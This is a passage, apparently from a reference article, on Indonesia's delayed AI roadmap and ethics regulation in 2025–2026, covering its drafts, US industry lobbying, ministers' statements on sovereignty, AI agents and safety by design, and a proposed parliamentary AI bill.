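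## AI roadmap, ethics rules and enforcement under Meutya Hafid, 2025–2026

Budi Arie had promised to follow the 2023 ethics circular with binding rules, but had not done so by the time Meutya took over. In January 2025, within days of her order creating the AI directorate, the government promised to complete an AI regulation in three months, according to The Jakarta Post's *Government vows to complete AI regulation in three months* (2025). The circular was to remain in use until then, but it was still in use nearly two years later. Prabowo had not signed either of the two draft presidential regulations meant to replace it, one containing a National AI Roadmap and the other a set of ethics rules.

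### A deadline that kept moving

The three months ended in April 2025. On 16 July the ministry announced plans to draft a presidential regulation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting*. It had also promised the roadmap for that month. Nezar denied that the roadmap was late, saying July was only the deadline for talks with outside groups, according to VOI's *Komdigi Calls To Conduct Public Test Roadmap AI In August*. *Slow regulation raises concerns over Indonesia's AI push* (Suhenda, 2025) reports that, after the launch of a national AI centre, experts warned that the government was developing the technology quickly but was slow to protect its users.

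On 7 August Nezar said that drafts of the roadmap and the regulation were ready for consultation. Seven working groups from ministries and agencies had held about 21 meetings in six weeks, some with more than 300 people, according to VOI's *Draft Roadmap And Perpres AI Completed*. He hoped to finish everything by the end of September.

The public consultation opened the next day and covered a white paper on the roadmap and a draft of the ethics guidelines. It was initially set to last two weeks. BSA (2025), a trade association of business software companies, called the timetable rushed and asked for four more weeks. The ministry added one week, extending the deadline to 29 August, according to VOI's *AI Presidential Decree Is Expected To Strengthen Regulations* (2025). The drafts then spent more than a year inside the government, so a longer consultation would have caused little extra delay.

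The ministry moved its target to October and then to early 2026. In late October 2025 Meutya said the draft was with the State Secretariat, which handles regulations for the president, and the Law Ministry was checking it against other rules, according to Juwita (2025), in *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*. The ministry missed the early 2026 target too. On 11 June Meutya announced that it had consulted companies in the United States, revised the draft and submitted it to the State Secretariat. The new target was sometime in 2026, according to Antara News' *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (2026).

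Official descriptions since then are hard to reconcile. On 27 July the ministry announced that both documents had been drafted, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 19 October Meutya said the government was still preparing them, according to Antara News' *Indonesia must determine its own AI development pace* (2026). Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026) reported that they were still unfinished at the end of that month. No signature had been reported by mid-November 2026.

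### What the roadmap contains

The roadmap builds on the National AI Strategy of 2020, which had struggled to keep up with generative AI since late 2022, according to GovInsider's *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap*. The roadmap keeps the strategy's four areas of work. The white paper adds investment and financing, and the development of practical uses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs closes consultation*.

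The number of priority sectors doubled from five to ten. Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026) lists them:

- food security
- health
- education
- economics and finance
- bureaucratic reform
- politics, law and security
- energy and the environment
- housing
- transport and infrastructure
- arts and the creative economy

The list covers most of what a government does, so it gives little guidance on what should come first, and the specific projects are more informative. Reuters saw the draft regulation in June 2026 and described a plan for ministries and regional governments to adopt AI from 2026 to 2029, above all in the president's own programmes (carried by Malay Mail, 2026). Juwita reported that the white paper had already proposed eight "quick win" projects, several of them for the same programmes.

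| Programme | Planned use of AI |
|---|---|
| Free school meals | Design menus for each region, monitor kitchen hygiene, predict demand, detect irregularities and give early warning of health emergencies |
| Free health screening and tuberculosis tests | Analyse the results |
| Food self-sufficiency | Forecast crop yields |
| Red-White cooperatives | Track financial reports |

The hardest test is the meals programme, which costs about US$15 billion. Tens of thousands of children suffered food poisoning in 2025, and in June 2026 the government dismissed the programme's head, who was also under arrest. Software could flag a kitchen that reports twice as many meals as its suppliers could support, but it is less useful if the kitchen's figures are false or nobody acts on the warning.

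According to the draft, AI could raise Indonesia's GDP by 12 percent, or US$366 billion, by 2030. If US$366 billion is 12 percent of GDP, the economy would be about US$3 trillion, roughly twice its size in 2024. The telecoms company Indosat and the advisory firm Twimbit estimated a much smaller gain of up to US$140 billion by the same year. Neither estimate is a forecast of the roadmap's own effect.

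Funding is the vaguest part of the roadmap. The government wants a "sovereign AI fund", mainly under the state wealth fund Danantara, with some money from private investors. The white paper scheduled the fund's creation for between 2027 and 2029 but did not specify its size. Indosat and Twimbit estimated that the country needs about US$3.2 billion for computing by 2030 and another US$968 million to train 400,000 people. The draft also suggests tax and other fiscal incentives for AI researchers.

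To develop AI talent, the ministry plans nationwide training, partnerships with universities and cooperation with global technology companies that would pass on their expertise, according to Polri's *Govt Launches AI Roadmap to Build Digital Sovereignty and Global Competitiveness* (2025). The ministry aims to turn Indonesia from a user of AI into a producer. Derwin Suhartono, a professor of AI at Bina Nusantara University, told Reuters that the country might remain a consumer of foreign products. He said a structured roadmap could help the government use AI, but that the execution so far was "all rhetoric".

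Komdigi would not run most of this work. Meutya calls the presidential regulation an umbrella, under which each ministry writes detailed rules for its own sector, and the roadmap provides for a task force to coordinate them. This addresses the old complaint that Kominfo was making rules for hospitals and banks it did not oversee. But it also adds another delay, because in October 2025 Meutya advised government institutions not to use AI until they had their own rules, which they were to write only after the roadmap came out. A ministry that followed her advice literally could not have started on any of the quick wins.

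### What the ethics draft contains

Meutya said the government had debated which aspects of AI to regulate first and chosen ethics, safety and security. The 2025 consultation draft drew on principles from UNESCO, the OECD and ASEAN. Judging by BSA's comments, it went well beyond the nine values of the 2023 circular. It divided responsibility among those who build and use AI, took account of how risky a system is, and included self-assessment and incident reporting.

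It was unclear whether the ethics rules would be binding. Nezar had promised rules that would apply in all institutions and be "more binding" than the circular, according to VOI's *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations*. The consultation document, however, was labelled a guideline. BSA pointed out that it made exceptions for national defence, national security and non-commercial use, which would be unnecessary if compliance were voluntary.

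By June 2026 the text had become a draft presidential regulation. Reuters reported that it would require government bodies to report AI risks, including deepfakes, misuse of biometric data and intellectual property violations. Officials said the coming rules would also focus on increasingly autonomous AI systems, according to MLex's *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems*.

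A presidential regulation can bind ministries but cannot create penalties for companies. Heru Sutadi, who heads the Indonesian ICT Institute, told The Jakarta Post that penalties for misusing AI could come only from existing laws, such as those on electronic transactions and personal data. The ethics regulation would therefore depend, like the circular, on a personal data law that was still not fully in force in October 2025.

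### What US companies wanted

American companies helped write the rules as well as commenting on them. Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to the roadmap draft, according to Wahyudi Djafar, who wrote parts of it and sits on the government's AI task force. He had welcomed the 2023 circular when he was director of ELSAM. In late June 2026, The Jakarta Post described the government as under pressure from large US technology companies (Juwita, 2026, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*).

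The US Chamber of Commerce set out its requests in May, after leading a business delegation to the region. Torres and Llewellyn (2026), two of its officials, asked for rules based on what a system can do and what it is for, with closer oversight in areas such as health care and finance. They also wanted trials in regulatory sandboxes, consistent rules across ministries and regular talks with industry. They linked these requests to Indonesia's bid to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and presented AI policy as a test of whether the country was ready.

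Much of this is reasonable. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans needs closer supervision than one that uses it to sort files. The ministry already agreed with part of this. Nezar proposed joint sandboxes with the Financial Services Authority, and the AI directorate is responsible for preparing such trials.

BSA, whose members include Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, had earlier made more contentious requests. It wanted the ethics guidelines to be explicitly voluntary and self-assessment to apply only to high-risk systems. It also asked the ministry to drop incident reporting. BSA argued that if an AI system at a dam failed, the operator might already have to report to the cybersecurity and infrastructure authorities, so a third report would add cost with little benefit.

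The dam example favours BSA. As a fallback, BSA proposed reporting only when a high-risk system caused serious physical damage, a safety risk or bodily injury. That would exclude faked pornographic videos and stolen face scans, the kinds of harm Indonesian officials mention most. The 2026 draft includes a duty to report such harms, but Reuters mentioned it only for government bodies. If private companies have no such duty, the industry got much of what it asked for.

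The ministry's public answer was conciliatory. Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, the director general whose department includes the AI directorate, said of the regulation in June, "This is not about compliance, it is an enabler." He cited a study in which about 80 percent of Indonesians had used AI but its contribution to productivity was only around 13 percent, and argued that the rules would help close the gap. The gap is not very meaningful because the two figures measure different things. Meutya had already changed the draft after the talks with US companies, though it is unclear how.

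In October she promised "predictable regulations" and stressed how much the government consulted technology companies, according to Sudrajat's *Menkomdigi Ungkap Indonesia Harus Tentukan Kecepatan Pengembangan “AI” Secara Berdaulat* (2026). But when she met the head of the US embassy in September, she said that cooperation on technology had to stay within Indonesia's national interest, according to RRI's *Indonesia Enhances AI Cooperation and Child Safety Online with United States* (2026).

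### Nezar on sovereignty and AI agents

Nezar, who still gave the ministry's most detailed statements on AI, defended the roadmap's five-year period. According to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026), he said in September 2026 that nobody had expected generative AI to become so powerful and that a ten-year policy might be too slow to change. The shorter period is a sensible response to what happened to the 2020 strategy, which was supposed to last until 2045.

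The delay weakens his argument, though, because a short plan adapts to new technology only if the government can also approve it quickly. The white paper set priorities for 2025–2029, according to *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The draft regulation starts in 2026, and more than eight months of that year had passed when Nezar spoke.

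His second theme was AI sovereignty, by which he means Indonesia's power to set priorities, rules and limits for the AI it uses. *Wamen Nezar* (Prayoga, 2026) reports that he distinguished this from data sovereignty at a conference in November. Suppose an Indonesian hospital stores its X-rays in Jakarta but needs a foreign company's model to read them. The images are under Indonesian control, but the company decides what the licence costs, how the model changes and whether the service continues.

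Nezar named two dangers of relying on a few global suppliers. A customer may build so much around one product that switching becomes too expensive (vendor lock-in), or a supplier may be able to turn off the service remotely (a "kill switch"). He wanted Indonesia to have more bargaining power, and its technology firms to do their own research instead of only distributing foreign products. He didn't want the country to build everything itself or stop working with foreign companies.

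This goes further than his London speech of 2023, in which he mainly asked global companies to share their technology. It is also expensive, because bargaining power depends on having an alternative. The fund that might pay for Indonesian models had no announced size. Microsoft and other companies that Indonesia might want to depend on less helped draft the plan. Their knowledge was probably useful, but they have little reason to make it easier for customers to leave.

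On finance, Nezar concentrated on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving advice. When AI is an assistant, a bank employee can catch a mistake before any money moves. An agent can make the transaction itself, perhaps with another company's agent, so an error reaches the customer directly. In August he called for rules on how much authority agents may have, how people supervise them, who is responsible for losses and what happens when agents deal with each other, according to Antara News' *Safeguards needed as agentic AI enters finance* (2026). The 2023 circular is almost no help here, since its limit on decisions "concerning humanity" doesn't specify when a bank's agent may transfer money.

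By October he was warning that such errors could cause "systemic economic chaos", in Antara News' paraphrase. In health care he feared wrong diagnoses and leaks of patient data. In August he had wanted the government to prepare regulations "starting now", but by October he said it should first map developments comprehensively so that the rules would not become too burdensome. Both positions are defensible, but the change would have left a bank that planned to introduce agents in 2026 unsure what to expect.

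### Meutya on safety and pace

At a business summit on 11 June 2026, Meutya argued that Indonesia, with 230 million people online, needed its own AI regulations. She cited World App, which the government blocked in 2025 over its collection of biometric data. She had been surprised by how many people lined up to have their eyes scanned in return for payment.

The example supports her only in part. The government used its older powers to stop the app without any AI regulation, just as Kominfo had cut off PayPal and Steam in 2022. Those powers did less to prevent the problem, because people had already handed over their data by the time officials noticed. Clear rules on biometrics might have deterred the company, but a presidential regulation without penalties would be a fairly weak deterrent.

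The ministry has firmer rules on children than on AI. Government Regulation 17 of 2025, known as PP Tunas, requires online platforms to protect children and restricts accounts for users under 16. The ministry summoned Google and Meta to check whether they complied, according to VOI's *Komdigi Calls Meta and Google to Check Compliance with PP TUNAS*. Because PP Tunas implements an existing law, it gives the ministry a stronger legal basis for enforcement than the AI drafts would. It covers online services in general, so it can apply to an AI product that children use on a platform, but it was not written as a safety standard for AI models.

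At a press conference on PP Tunas on 7 October, Meutya applied similar thinking to AI. She supported "safety by design", meaning that developers build in protections from the start. She said this takes time and that sophisticated technology should not go ahead without enough work on its risks. She added that Indonesia was not asking for a slowdown of AI as such, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges 'safety by design' in global AI development* (2026). In practice, safety by design and a slowdown may differ little, since a developer that spends longer on safety will usually release its model later.

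Twelve days later, at a technology conference in Bali, she said Indonesia should set its own pace on AI, according to its people's skills and its capacity. She noted that President Trump wanted American companies to speed up, while some of those companies thought AI was already moving too fast, and said Indonesia should follow neither.

Indonesia can set the pace of its own use of AI, for example by deciding when hospitals may rely on a diagnostic tool or which systems ministries buy. It has very little influence over how quickly foreign companies develop new models, and Indonesians can start using many of them on the day they are released. The government can block access to a model, but blocking is too crude to control how quickly people adopt it.

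### Decrees or a law

In September 2026 The Jakarta Post's editorial board wrote in *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) that relying only on executive orders and decrees was "fundamentally insufficient for a technology this consequential". Heru had similarly said a year earlier that Indonesia should ideally have a dedicated AI law. Businesses also wanted firm rules because caution over the unclear regulations was holding back investment, according to The Jakarta Post's *Businesses seek AI regulatory clarity as caution hampers investment* (2026).

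The ministry replies, much as Nezar did, that the president can change a presidential regulation without a vote in parliament, so the rules can keep up with the technology. But that doesn't justify having no law, because parliament could pass a short one that creates penalties and names a supervisor, and leave technical details to regulations that the government can revise. The ministry's better argument is that the Personal Data Protection Law had shown how little a law achieves without implementing rules and a supervisory body.

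In November, parliament's Commission I, which Meutya had led before she became minister, proposed an AI bill for the 2027 National Legislative Programme, the list of bills that parliament plans to work on that year. Its deputy chair, Dave Laksono, said the need was urgent and Indonesia was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore, according to Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*. He added that the medium-term list would also be acceptable. The commission was still working on bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting, and it left the decision to parliament's Legislation Body.

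Bob Hasan, who chairs that body, was open to including the bill if it had an academic draft, the study that explains why a law is necessary and what it should contain. Without one, he said, the bill would go on the medium-term list.
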